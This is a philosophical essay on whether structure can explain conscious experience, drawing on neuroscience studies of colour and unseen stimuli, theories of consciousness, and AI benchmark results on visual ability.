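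Illusionists reject it for a different reason. They argue that introspection misleads us because the brain monitors its own states in a simplified way. As a result, people believe that their experiences have simple, indescribable qualities, although no brain state has such qualities. On this view, science has to explain why we are so sure that something is left over, but not the leftover itself. Chalmers groups views of this kind with those that define consciousness by what it does, such as making information available for speech and action. Both hold that people are conscious only in that sense, and they differ mainly over whether to call it "consciousness".

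The best argument for illusionism uses zombies. A person's zombie twin has the same brain events but no experience. It would also insist that it was conscious, and those events would fully explain why. So they seem to explain the person's insistence too, whether or not there is any extra quality. Chalmers replies that our reason for believing we are conscious is the experience itself, not anything we say about it, so he thinks the zombie lacks this reason and doesn't even have the same belief. But he admits that if experience has no physical effects, it seems a lucky coincidence that what we say about it is true.

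Critics of illusionism object that anyone who seems to themselves to be in pain really is in pain. Chalmers similarly says that if something feels conscious, it is conscious. Illusionists can answer that by "seem" they mean "judge". A person can judge that a magician has made a coin vanish, and that judgement explains their surprise even though the coin didn't vanish. But pain doesn't strike most people as a judgement. To make their view convincing, illusionists need a detailed account of how the brain produces the conviction that pain is more than a judgement, and why that conviction is so hard to give up.

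### The premise that carries the dispute

The table shows how each position responds to the argument.

| Position | Premise rejected | Source of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | None | An addition to the physical world |
| Materialism on the model of water | None | A brute identity with brain activity |
| Russellian monism | Physics, if "physical" includes the filling | The intrinsic nature of matter |
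| Stoljar's Nagelian monism | Physics or experience, depending on what "structural" means | Properties that an ideal physics might describe |
| Structural qualia, modal structure and integrated information theory | Experience | A structure in the brain |
| Ontic structural realism extended to the mind | Experience | Structure, like everything else |
| Illusionism | Experience | No source is needed beyond the brain's judgements |

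Nobody in the table relies on rejecting the deduction premise, because if someone deduced experience from structure, Chalmers would conclude that the concept of experience had been structural all along. Any counterexample to the deduction premise would become a counterexample to the experience premise. The physics premise affects whether materialism is true, but not whether structure is enough to explain experience. The dispute over structure therefore depends on the experience premise.

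The support for that premise comes mainly from the Mary and zombie thought experiments, but the argument was meant to explain why those thought experiments are persuasive. So the argument is useful for showing what these cases have in common and that more physics of the same kind is unlikely to help, but it gives a committed structuralist little new reason to change their mind. Structuralists have not deduced the existence of experience from structure either. When they move from explaining what experience is like to explaining why there is any, they assert that experience is identical to some structure or try to explain away the appearance that anything is missing. Either response could be correct, but neither yet shows us why a certain structure should come with experience.

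### What correlations could still show

Two papers from 2025 set the deduction aside. In *Structure & Quality*, Williams, who thinks the deduction is impossible, asks how much we could still learn about either structure or quality from the other. The five possibilities are that qualities are absent or irrelevant, that structure determines quality, that quality determines structure, that both are needed to predict what happens next, and that either is enough by itself. If structure determines quality, as in the coloured Game of Life, that still doesn't settle which structural states have a quality. On an emergentist view, some states have none, and these are the ones without experience, while on a panpsychist view every state has one.

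Williams measures how well B predicts A by the share of uncertainty about A that knowing B removes:

Z(A | B) = 1 − H(A | B) / H(A)

H(A) is the uncertainty about A in bits, and H(A | B) is the average uncertainty that remains once B is known. (The printed formula omits the "1 −", but the paper's example works only with it.) Suppose there are three equally likely structural states, two of which feel red and one blue. Structure predicts quality perfectly, so Z is 1. To predict structure from quality, we start with log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty, about 1.585. Seeing blue removes all of it and seeing red leaves 1 bit, so on average 0.667 bits remain and Z is about 0.579.

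The measure works only if the qualities vary. Suppose we count just two qualities, "some experience" and "none". If every state had experience, or if none did, there would be no uncertainty to remove, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Correlations can't distinguish those two cases. They are more useful for comparing stimuli that people see with stimuli they don't, but researchers then have to rely on people's reports, and zombies would give the same reports.

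*Qualia & Natural Selection* (Williams, 2025) applies the idea to evolution. Natural selection acts on structure, because an animal's body and nervous system determine how many offspring it has. It can favour certain qualities only indirectly, through their link with structure. The fidelity of that link, ŝ, is the square root of the share of variation in quality that structure accounts for. If fitness is unrelated to the rest of the variation, the correlation between fitness and quality can't exceed ŝ. In a simulation with a fidelity of 0.006, the structural trait improved over the generations while the quality varied chaotically.

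Williams also derives a tighter limit, ŝ multiplied by the correlation between fitness and structure, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose a trait is equally often −1, 0 or 1. Animals at either extreme have one offspring and feel pleasure, while those in the middle have none and feel neutral. The two extremes cancel out, so the correlation between fitness and the trait is zero. That makes the limit zero, even though pleasantness correlates perfectly with fitness. The limit does hold when quality rises or falls in a straight line with the trait.

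The looser limit could still help rule out theories that make the link between nervous systems and feelings mostly random. Pain usually accompanies injury, and if selection is responsible for this fit, the link can't be very noisy. But this follows only if we assume that injured animals feel something. In this model, fitness depends on structure alone, so zombies with the same nervous systems would have pulled away from fire just as quickly and left just as many descendants.

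## Structure as a necessary part of a fuller account

Someone who doubts that structure explains why there is any experience can still think that no experience occurs without the right structure. Let c be the character of some visual experience, S a structure and X a further condition. This weaker position then consists of three claims:

- Whenever someone has an experience with character c, something in their brain has the structure S.
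- S can also occur without an experience of that character.
- S and X together are enough for one.

S could occur without experience or with a different experience, so X might have to explain why experience occurs, part of its character, or both.

If X is itself structural, we could combine it with S into a larger structure that is sufficient on its own, and structuralism would survive in a wider form. We can test whether X is structural by imagining a copy of the system made from other materials, with all the same causal relations among its parts. If the copy would necessarily meet X too, then X is structural. By this test, containing a feedback loop is a structural condition, but containing iron is not.

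### Telling a basis from a coincidence

Brain activity can accompany an experience without being its basis. It might come just before or after the experience, share a cause with it, or be a common side effect. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) propose that the neural basis of a family of experiences, such as colour experiences, must share the structure of that family. On their view, activity that lacks this structure is only a statistical correlate, however reliably it accompanies the experiences.

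Fink and colleagues illustrate this with a 2009 brain-scanning study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who showed people eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a circle of hues. In the visual area V4, the eight activity patterns also formed a closed loop, and red's pattern was closer to orange's than to green's. The patterns in the primary visual cortex, V1, formed no such loop, although a computer could identify the colours more accurately from V1 than from V4. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the basis of colour experience and that V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage. In 2013, Brouwer and Heeger used a different colour space and again found that V4 reflected the similarities between colours better than V1 did.

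The constraint only ranks candidates. V4 didn't match the colour circle perfectly, and another area might match it equally well. A simple family of experiences, such as hunger and fullness, has so little structure that almost any part of the brain could match it. Even the circle of eight colours has 16 symmetries, eight rotations (counting the identity) and eight reflections, so the loop in V4 couldn't show by itself which pattern went with red. Brouwer and Heeger knew which pattern went with red because they had chosen the colours.

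Fink and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, which they call phenomenal holism. If a colour's relations to all other colours determine what it looks like, then a single brain state can't be sufficient for seeing red, because it also matters which other states the system could be in. People with red-green colour blindness would then experience every colour, including blue, differently from other people. This prediction depends on structuralism and doesn't follow from the constraint alone. If colours have intrinsic qualities, blue could look the same to colour-blind people as to everyone else.

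### Structures that the brain uses

A matching structure might be there without doing anything. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that it counts only if it influences the judgements by which researchers measure experience:

1. Some neural structure mirrors the structure of experience.
2. Under normal conditions, people's similarity judgements reflect the structure of experience.
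3. The first premise can account for the second only if the neural structure also shapes those judgements in a way that preserves its relations.
4. So a testable theory of this kind must look for neural structures that shape the judgements.

They turn the conclusion into four criteria. Changing the structure must affect later processing (sensitivity), and small changes must have small effects (organisation). Later processes must use the relations among the brain states and not just the individual states (exploitation). An account of the structure must also include its connections to the rest of the brain (contextualisation).

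The physical layout of the cortex fails the first criterion, because moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would not change what the brain does. To see how a structure can fail the third criterion, suppose three neurons each prefer one colour but also respond to similar ones, and the next stage passes on only the strongest response.

| Colour shown | Responses of the red, orange and blue neurons | What the next stage passes on |
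|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Orange | 0.6, 1, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | 0, 0.1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the original responses, red is 0.57 from orange and 1.50 from blue. At the next stage, every colour is 1.41 from every other. The brain could still name each colour correctly, but it would have lost the information that red resembles orange. Paßler and Doerig note that other researchers have proposed this kind of readout for colour. V4 could therefore match the colour space without being the source of anyone's similarity judgements.

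Their example for the fourth criterion compares colour with emotion. Colours can be arranged on a plane with red-green and yellow-blue axes, and feelings on a plane with axes from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. The two planes might have the same local structure, in which case a record of activity in one wouldn't show whether the person was seeing a colour or having a feeling. Paßler and Doerig conclude that the computational context, meaning what feeds into the activity and what uses it, helps determine the content of the experience. This further condition is structural, because a copy with all the same connections would have the same context.

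The third premise is stronger than the argument can support. Two thermometers in a room agree without affecting each other, because the room heats both. Similarly, an earlier visual area might shape the basis of colour experience by one route and the judgements by another. The judgements would then be a good guide to experience even though its basis didn't influence them. Paßler and Doerig could answer that this agreement would be fragile, since damage to one route would break it. That is a good reason to prefer structures that influence judgements, but it doesn't show that only those structures can underlie experience.

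They also use their criteria to exclude the cause-effect structures of integrated information theory. On that theory, inhibiting a silent neuron changes the experience, but the person would report nothing new because the brain's activity stays the same. This argument works only if the inhibition ends before the neuron would have fired. Longer inhibition would stop the neuron from responding to other colours, and the person's similarity judgements would eventually change too.

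### Why expect a match at all

Kleiner objects to the underlying assumption that a structure-preserving mapping connects experience with the brain. The fact that such mappings are natural in mathematics doesn't justify assuming one here. A mapping relates two structures that are already specified. If we know only the structure of experience, we can always define relations among brain states to match it, much as in Newman's proof. Most accounts of scientific explanation also require information about how experience would differ if the brain were different, and the mapping doesn't provide it.

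Kleiner compares the brain to a computer game. The game's code determines what appears on the screen, but no part of the code is laid out like the scene. Brain activity might likewise determine an experience without sharing its structure. But the computer's graphics memory stores the picture point by point, which weakens the comparison. Brain activity, too, might match the structure of experience at one stage of processing and not at others, as Fink and colleagues expect.

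If every theory had to provide a structure-preserving mapping, integrated information theory would be false before anyone tested it. The theory calculates the structure of an experience from a physical description of the brain, but Kleiner notes that this calculation isn't a structure-preserving mapping.

The best available justification is probably the evidence so far. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* reports that, across the senses, distances between neural patterns often track judgements of similarity. Researchers may also find general mathematical mappings between neurons and qualities, which would be better than a match. *Linking the Structure of Neuronal Mechanisms to the Structure of Qualia* expresses this hope and compares such mappings to E = mc². That equation tells us how much energy an object would have if its mass were different, so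 a law of this kind would supply the information that Kleiner finds missing.

Kleiner's distinction between structural methods and structuralism applies here too. A dualist can accept V4's loop as evidence about where colour experience arises, as long as similar qualities go with similar brain activity.

### Patterns from pictures that nobody saw

If structure is necessary but not sufficient, the brain might sometimes have the right structure without the experience. Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, looked for such cases in brain scans of seven people, who each completed 1,728 trials over six days. In each trial, one of 96 grey pictures appeared between bursts of visual noise. Half of the pictures showed animate things. The participants judged whether the thing pictured was animate and reported a clear experience, a glimpse or no experience.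 On average, the pictures stayed on screen for 47 milliseconds in the clear trials and 25 in the unseen ones.

Mei and Soto used an artificial vision network to describe each picture with 300 numbers. They used one person's clear trials to build a model that predicted brain activity from these numbers, then used the model to predict another person's activity in unseen trials. They measured how much the predicted activity patterns differed for each of the 4,560 pairs of pictures, did the same for the actual patterns, and correlated the two sets of differences. They repeated this in small regions across the whole brain and for all 42 ways of choosing one person to build the model and another to test it.

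The correlations were above chance in the visual pathway and in frontal and parietal areas, even when the researchers included only the four participants who couldn't tell animate from inanimate pictures in unseen trials. (The other three could, somewhat like people with blindsight.) So the geometry of unseen pictures partly resembled that of seen ones, even in different people.

The resemblance was very slight. The maps of the results use a scale from 0 to 0.03, and a correlation of 0.03 corresponds to about 0.1 per cent of shared variation. The maps for clearly seen pictures use the same scale, so the low correlations probably reflect noisy scans more than a loss of structure in unseen trials. However, the result may depend largely on the division between animate and inanimate pictures, which form clear clusters in the network's descriptions. Mei and Soto also compared brain activity with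 the network's predictions, not with people's judgements of similarity, so the geometry they found may not be the geometry of experience.

In another study, seen and unseen shapes produced different patterns of brain activity. Huang, Urale and colleagues (2023), in *The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex*, analysed brain scans of seven people looking at squares and diamonds made of small fragments. The shapes reversed their contrast about three times a second in visible trials and 120 times a second in invisible ones, when people should see only grey. Invisible shapes still produced repeatable patterns in early visual areas. These patterns didn't resemble those for visible shapes and mostly didn't resemble one another, whereas the patterns for different visible shapes were strongly alike. Huang and colleagues suggest that without awareness the early visual cortex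 registers the fragments but doesn't combine them. However, the flicker rate also differed between visible and invisible trials, so awareness may not account for the whole difference. In higher visual areas, the analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.45 or more.

Dijkstra, van Gaal and colleagues (2021) report another negative result in *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli*. Earlier work had found that imagining something produces neural patterns similar to those from seeing it, but they found no such overlap between imagined and unconsciously processed stimuli. Failing to find an overlap doesn't prove that there is none.

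If an unseen picture produced all the structure of a seen one, structure couldn't be sufficient for the presence of experience. No experiment has found such a case. Mei and Soto's results suggest that some of the structure survives without awareness, but a structuralist can reply that experience depends on the part that doesn't survive. This reply is ad hoc unless the structuralist identifies that part in advance. Lyre's theory avoids the problem because it uses a separate mechanism to explain why experience is present. Participants might also have had a fleeting experience that they couldn't report, in which case the unseen trials weren't free of experience.

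The difference between seeing and not seeing could also be the strength of neural activity. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) reviews recordings from electrodes inside patients' skulls and concludes that the high-frequency activity faces evoke in the ventral visual cortex correlates with conscious perception of them. Activity can become stronger without changing its geometry. If every response doubles, the distances between patterns also double, and their proportions stay the same.

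### Broadcasting and monitoring

Many theories of consciousness add a process that acts on sensory activity. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) examines how well these theories fit with quality spaces and distinguishes two claims about what a person experiences. On the instantiated-relations view, people experience only the relations among things they are currently experiencing, such as the contrast between a red tomato and its white plate. On the whole-structure view, the entire space of possible colours affects how the red looks. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where someone is relative to everything else on the map.

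| Theory | What makes a sensory state conscious | Fit with the whole-structure view |
|---|---|---|
| Localist theories | Activity within sensory areas | Good |
| Stanislas Dehaene's workspace theory | The brain copies the full content and broadcasts it | Difficult |
| David Rosenthal's higher-order theory | A thought represents the state by its place in the quality space | Difficult |
| Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring | A monitor classifies the signal as coming from the outside world | Difficult |
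| Higher-order state space | A monitor tags the signal as reliable enough | Good |
| Global playground | Many areas share the signal for several hundred milliseconds | Good |

The difficulty arises for theories that require a second representation to reproduce the relations a person experiences. If the whole structure affects how red looks, the second representation would have to reproduce all of it. There is little sign of this in the prefrontal cortex, where information about a picture fades faster than in sensory areas and the dimensions of the neural code stretch or shrink depending on the task.

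Fleming and Shea describe an experiment that could decide between the two views. Suppose researchers disabled the neurons needed for seeing blue, then artificially produced exactly the activity that normally accompanies red. Red should now look different if the whole-structure view is right, and the same if the instantiated-relations view is right. The activity would have to stay constant, because everyone expects red to look different if its own activity changes. In a 2017 study by Song and colleagues, training that strengthened the connections between two places in the visual field also changed the perceived distance between untrained places. This suggests that local connections affect perceived space, but the training may also have changed the activity.

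Broadcasting and monitoring are structural conditions, since a copy with the same connections would do both. If one of these theories is right, the similarity structure of sensory activity isn't enough, but a larger structure that includes the broadcaster or monitor might be. The earlier question would still apply, because we would need to know why the larger structure should come with experience.

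Mei and Soto think their results favour monitoring. Frontal and parietal areas carried information about pictures that nobody reported seeing, so Mei and Soto doubt that these areas contribute to consciousness by broadcasting information. But information that researchers can extract from a scan may be too weak for the rest of the brain to use, as Paßler and Doerig's exploitation criterion implies. A workspace theorist could say that the information reached these areas without being available for broadcast. Also, when Mei and Soto included only the four participants who couldn't classify unseen pictures, they couldn't decode the pictures' category from prefrontal activity at a statistically significant level, though the small sample made an effect harder to detect.

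### How sights change with movement

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë looked for the missing condition outside the brain. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they propose that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and that the experience of seeing occurs when an organism masters the laws connecting its movements to changes in its sensory input. They argue that an internal picture of the world would not be enough, because we would still have to explain how the picture produced visual consciousness. A tomato's image grows as someone walks towards it and vanishes when they shut their eyes. A radio gets louder as they approach but doesn't go quiet when they shut their eyes. On this account, seeing and hearing would feel different even if sounds filled a two-dimensional field as colours do, because sounds and colours would still change differently with movement.

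O'Regan and Noë cite sensory substitution as evidence. In experiments that Paul Bach-y-Rita began in the 1960s, blind people used a camera connected to a grid of vibrating points on their backs. After practising with a camera that they moved themselves, some perceived objects as being in front of them instead of feeling patterns on their skin. The signals arrived through the nerves of touch but changed with movement roughly as visual signals do, so their account explains this result well. The result is weaker evidence about the character of the experience, because someone can tell where an object is without it looking like anything to them.

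Dreams are the most obvious problem. A dreamer can see a tomato with closed eyes and an almost motionless body, so movement isn't changing what the eyes receive. One answer is that mastery is a skill the brain keeps during sleep, but people also keep it in dreamless sleep and while they are failing to see a masked picture. The skill must therefore be in use for an experience to occur, and in a dream the brain has to use it without interacting with the world. That makes internal activity sufficient for at least some visual experiences, which is close to the view that O'Regan and Noë wanted to replace.

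Sensorimotor mastery is also a structural condition. It consists of relations between movements and sensations, and a body made of other materials could have the same relations. A structuralism based on it would include the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. It would also conflict with integrated information theory, which holds that the same brain state feels the same in a dream as in waking life.

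### Living matter

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. The same program can run on different machines, but Seth thinks what a brain does is much harder to separate from what it is made of. Its cells use energy to maintain and rebuild themselves, and Seth connects the most basic forms of experience with the brain's regulation of the body.

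Every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is alive. But all of these creatures also consist of cells and share distant ancestors, so this doesn't show which shared property matters. Life is not sufficient for consciousness, since people under deep anaesthesia are alive but unconscious. It also can't explain why someone sees one picture and misses another, because the same living brain processes both. At most, life determines which systems can have experiences, and something else has to determine which of their states are conscious.

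Whether this condition is structural depends on what counts as living. One possible definition of an organism is a network of processes that continually produce the network's own parts. That is a pattern of causal relations, so an artificial system could in principle have it. A computer that simulated an organism would not, because the simulated processes wouldn't build or repair the computer. This definition is compatible with structuralism if the structure includes metabolism.

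If the chemistry itself matters, the copy made from other materials would have no experience, even if its cell-sized parts had all the same causes and effects. A structuralist could respond by including relations at a finer scale, where carbon and silicon atoms interact differently with their neighbours. That would answer the counterexample, but almost nothing except another living brain would share a structure that included every chemical detail. It would then be unclear how calling it a structure differed from calling it living matter.

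## Structure, visual ability and intelligence

A phone can recognise its owner's face even though it isn't alive. Whatever experience requires, a system's material matters to its abilities only if it changes what the system can do. The claim that structure is enough for ability is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it is enough for experience.

### Why ability is structural

A system has an ability if it would respond suitably in a range of circumstances, including some that never arise. Suppose a device lights a lamp whenever its light detector has registered an odd number of flashes. It would be a contradiction to accept a full list of what the lamp would do after every possible series of flashes but deny that the device can tell odd from even. Many people see no such contradiction in accepting a full description of a brain and denying that it has any experience.

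Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give an exact version of this idea. Let o(x) be a system's output when its internal state is x, and let δ\*(x, w) be the state it reaches from x after a series of inputs w. The future behaviour of x is then

b_x(w) = o(δ\*(x, w))

Two states x and y count as the same functional state if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w. Suppose the device has four internal states, 0 to 3, and each flash moves it to the next, with 3 leading back to 0. The lamp is on in states 1 and 3. States 0 and 2 have the same future behaviour, as do 1 and 3, so the device has only two functional states. A simpler device with two internal states has the same functional structure. Any two systems that respond in the same way to every series of inputs have isomorphic functional structures.

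A device that counts clicks instead of flashes also has this structure, so the structure alone doesn't make the ability visual. We have to add that the inputs are light. Karl's critic found that descriptions of experience are missing something similar. It is easy to add the missing detail for a detector, because anyone can check whether it responds to light or to sound, but there is no comparable check for whether another creature's experiences are of colours or of smells.

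Some people would also deny that a system was intelligent if it only looked up prepared answers. A table with a verdict on every black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. By Kanai and Ma's definition, it would have the same functional structure as any other system that gave the same verdicts. This is a good reason for a description of intelligence to include more than that structure, such as the steps that lead to an answer and how much a system must learn before it can handle something new. But these are also relations, either among a system's parts or between its past and its performance. A structural description of intelligence can therefore be complete, as long as it covers more than inputs and outputs.

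### Grounding and bodies

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that relations among symbols are not enough to give the symbols meaning. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one string of characters to another without finding out what any of them meant. Harnad proposed connecting the basic symbols to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes by sight can recognise the first zebra it sees if it has been told that a zebra is a striped horse.

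This objection works against any description that includes only the symbols. But Harnad's solution, grounding, adds relations between symbols, sensors and things in the world. A copy made from other materials could have the same relations, so grounding is a structural condition. Harnad later allowed that even a fully grounded robot might feel nothing, in which case grounding would explain what the robot could do but not whether it had any experience.

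John Searle's Chinese room raises a related problem. In it, a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Kanai and Ma agree that following formal rules isn't sufficient for understanding. But they reply that if the whole room had the same internal causal organisation as a system that does understand, a critic would have to say what the room lacked, and that couldn't be the ability to answer the questions.

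Requiring a body also extends the structure beyond the brain. Whether a gap is wide enough to walk through depends on the walker as well as the gap, so we can't tell from a description of the brain alone whether the walker judges such gaps correctly. Kanai and Ma accept cases like this and include the body and its surroundings in the system whenever they belong to the relevant organisation. We therefore can't say what a brain or a program can do until we know what it is connected to.

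A program printed on paper can't recognise anything, but a computer running it might, because the computer has the causal structure that Chalmers (2002), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, requires of anything that implements a computation. Kanai and Ma discuss the familiar point that a simulated stomach doesn't digest real food. A simulated robot can't catch a real ball either. But a simulated visual system connected to a real camera can recognise real cups, because recognition only requires producing the right output for the incoming light.

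### A network that handles unseen rotations

An account of intelligence should explain how a system copes with things it has never encountered. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) shows how one kind of structure can help a system do this. Wang trained small networks to predict the result of an action, such as pushing a block, but showed them only a limited range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees.

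Each network has an encoder, which turns an observation into an internal state, and a predictor f, which takes an internal state z and an action a and gives the next internal state. In some of the networks, Wang made both parts equivariant to rotations. For the predictor, this means that for every rotation g

f(ρ(g)z, g·a) = ρ(g)f(z, a)

Here ρ(g) rotates the internal state without changing its length. If the scene and the action rotate together, the predicted state and the true state both rotate by ρ(g), and so does the error, which is the difference between them. For example, if the error is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5. After a quarter-turn it becomes (−0.4, 0.3), which also has length 0.5. An equivariant network must therefore predict equally well in every orientation, including those absent from its training.

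Wang measured this by dividing the error in the worst unseen orientations by the error in the training orientations. A ratio of 1 means that unfamiliar orientations made no difference.

| Test | Equivariant network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations in two dimensions | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Rotations in three dimensions | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Rotations and shifts in three dimensions | 1.00 | 24.8 (157 in the worst run) |
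| Recorded movements of a real robot's hand | 1.00 | 11 |

The first three figures for the ordinary network are medians over several training runs. Wang attributes the extreme errors in the third test to unfamiliar positions rather than rotations. The equivariant networks were 4.5 to 7.4 times smaller than the ordinary ones, so their advantage didn't come from being larger.

As Wang points out, the ratios of 1.00 mostly confirm that the code was correct, since the proof guarantees them. The experiments also showed that training did not destroy the symmetry and that an ordinary network with the same data failed badly. When the networks controlled a simulated arm that pushed a block into position, unfamiliar orientations increased the ordinary network's error in the block's angle by 9.6 degrees on average. The equivariant network did no worse than in familiar orientations.

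However, the equivariant network's error in the three-dimensional test was not low. It was about 0.43 in every orientation, on a scale where predicting no change at all scores 1. The network fitted the familiar orientations no better than the ordinary network did.

Ordinary networks can also learn most of this ability from examples. When Wang trained them on copies of the data rotated to cover every orientation, their ratios fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. An agent can therefore come close to tracking rotations without the exact symmetry that Ruffini's argument requires.

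The guarantee also holds only if the world has the same symmetry as the network. A cup slides the same way across a table whichever wall the table faces, but turning the cup upside down spills the coffee. When Wang made the simulated world less symmetric, the equivariant network's error in unseen orientations rose, though it stayed below the ordinary network's even when the symmetry was more than half broken.

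Within these limits, we can see why this structure produces this ability. Nobody has similarly derived the look of red from a symmetry.

### What leading models can do with images

The best general-purpose AI models are now better than most people at some visual tasks and much worse at others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results on unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with its best setup. In a run at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

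The model's score depended on the software connecting it to the games. At the highest effort setting, it scored 62.7 per cent when the software let it keep only the notes it wrote, and 98.6 per cent when the software preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Since the model was the same in both cases, the ability belonged to the model and its memory together. This supports the view that a structural description of an ability must include what the system is connected to.

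People still do far better than AI models on questions that people can answer at a glance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone had stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1 per cent correctly, compared with 53.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 55.4 per cent on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test, a difference within the margin of error.

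Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra the questions without the pictures. Its score fell to 6.6 per cent, so it had been using the pictures. They examined 8,573 wrong answers from all the models and traced 53 per cent to misperceiving something visible, 41 per cent to misjudging something that wasn't shown, and only 5 per cent to faulty logic. When the models were wrong about what would fit or what was within reach, it was mainly because they misjudged sizes. The test doesn't show that lacking a body caused these errors, though someone who thinks vision needs a body might expect them.

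Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MarrBench*, found another weakness by asking ten models to draw what they saw. A model might, for example, have to mark the exact outline of every object in a picture. It could look at the picture and zoom in, but it had to write a program to draw the answer. The program had no access to the picture, so the model could not pass the work to ordinary image-processing software. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 65.2 points out of 100 over 54 kinds of task. Every model scored higher for getting the rough content right than for placing it accurately, with gaps of 14.0 to 36.4 points.

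These results show that recognising a thing, locating its edges and judging what it makes possible are separate abilities, so an explanation of one may not explain the others. They don't suggest that there is any visual ability that structure can't explain.

### One source for intelligence and consciousness

*Consciousness and AI* (Butlin, 2026) notes that people often regard consciousness as the mark of true intelligence. *Systems Explaining Systems* (Semmler, 2026) suggests why the two might occur together. It proposes that intelligence is the capacity to form connections among signals, actions and internal states, and to use those connections to guide behaviour, and that consciousness arises when parts of a system learn the connections that other parts follow.

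Semmler's example is an animal that sees a shadow in a forest. A simple animal flees because ancestors that fled survived more often, but nothing in the animal represents this reason. In a more complex animal, a higher system receives signals from the systems for sight, threat, movement and reward. It can learn that a shadow in dense forest makes the animal flee, and that fleeing leads to safety. It then feeds this knowledge back to the lower systems, so the same shadow might cause no alarm at home. A further layer could learn that the threat system is usually right in forests but often wrong in the open. Semmler calls the result an understanding of one's own actions and internal states, and claims that with enough of it "conscious experience emerges inevitably".

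This is a plausible account of how an animal could come to monitor and correct itself, but self-monitoring is just another ability, and the argument doesn't explain why a system that models its own flight from shadows should also feel anything. A zombie twin would contain the same model. The proposal may also require too much, because looking at a clear blue sky doesn't obviously involve understanding one's own behaviour.

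Semmler objects that integrated information theory describes the structure of consciousness but not its function. Semmler's framework does give consciousness a function, but Semmler accepts that the framework makes no new predictions that would distinguish it from related theories, so for now its main support is that it fits what neuroscientists already know.

### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can still respond to things there, a condition called blindsight. Schubert's *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem* describes people who can correctly "guess" whether stripes on a screen are vertical or horizontal while insisting that they can't see the screen.

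If the reports are accurate, blindsight shows that some visual abilities don't require visual experience. But it doesn't show this for all visual abilities. As Schubert notes, people with blindsight respond to far less than sighted people do. They also tend to need prompting to guess, and don't spontaneously use what they detect. Experience, or whatever normally accompanies it, could still be necessary for the rest of human vision.

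The reports may also be misleading. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight have faint and abnormal visual experiences, but say they see nothing because they are cautious about what counts as seeing. If Phillips is right, their visual ability and visual experience are both weak, and blindsight doesn't show that the ability can exist without the experience.

### Sight through words

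Schubert also imagines someone more capable, Alice, who is blind but wears glasses that use computer vision to describe her surroundings in her ear. She greets a friend by name, asks about her new haircut and admires the sunset. She behaves much as if she could see, although colours and shapes reach her only as words. Bob is deaf and reads descriptions of sounds on his glasses, while Charlene can't feel pain and wears a suit that warns her of injuries. Schubert concludes that we can't tell from behaviour whether someone has a particular kind of experience.

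The case assumes that words can carry enough information for someone to act like a sighted person. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so Alice would hear only two or three words before a ball that took a second to reach her arrived. Schubert concedes that she would need touch and a sense of her own body to get around, and perhaps beeps to help her grasp things. The results from Tang and colleagues also suggest that a correct description can leave out a lot.

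Alice also still has conscious experience, since she hears the descriptions, and the glasses do much of the visual processing. The case shows that she can talk about a sunset without a visual experience of her own, but it doesn't establish whether the glasses have any. It is a good argument against inferring visual experience from suitable remarks, as we would usually do when judging a robot.

Schubert explains what Alice lacks largely in structural terms. On this account, a sighted person's brain maintains a detailed three-dimensional model of visible surfaces, with a colour and brightness at every point. Alice has labels such as "cup" but lacks this model of surfaces. In a sighted person, the label attaches directly to the points that belong to the cup, so the person can examine any part of it more closely.

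A robot could have both. Schubert describes a system that already tags about 200 points as a chair and about 100 as the cushion on it. Schubert thinks visual consciousness also requires the ability to search for arbitrary details, such as the patches of colour on the cushion, which the system can't yet do. But Schubert doesn't claim that a robot with the full structure would definitely have experiences. Alice is therefore a counterexample to the idea that the right behaviour guarantees experience, but not to structuralism.

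### A computer that copies four logic gates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compare simple systems with a computer programmed to do everything those systems do. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes an example in which a computer with 117 logic gates simulates a system with four. The four gates work together as one system, so they have an integrated cause-effect structure. The computer as a whole does not, because it can be divided without any loss of integrated information. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have small structures, but these would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

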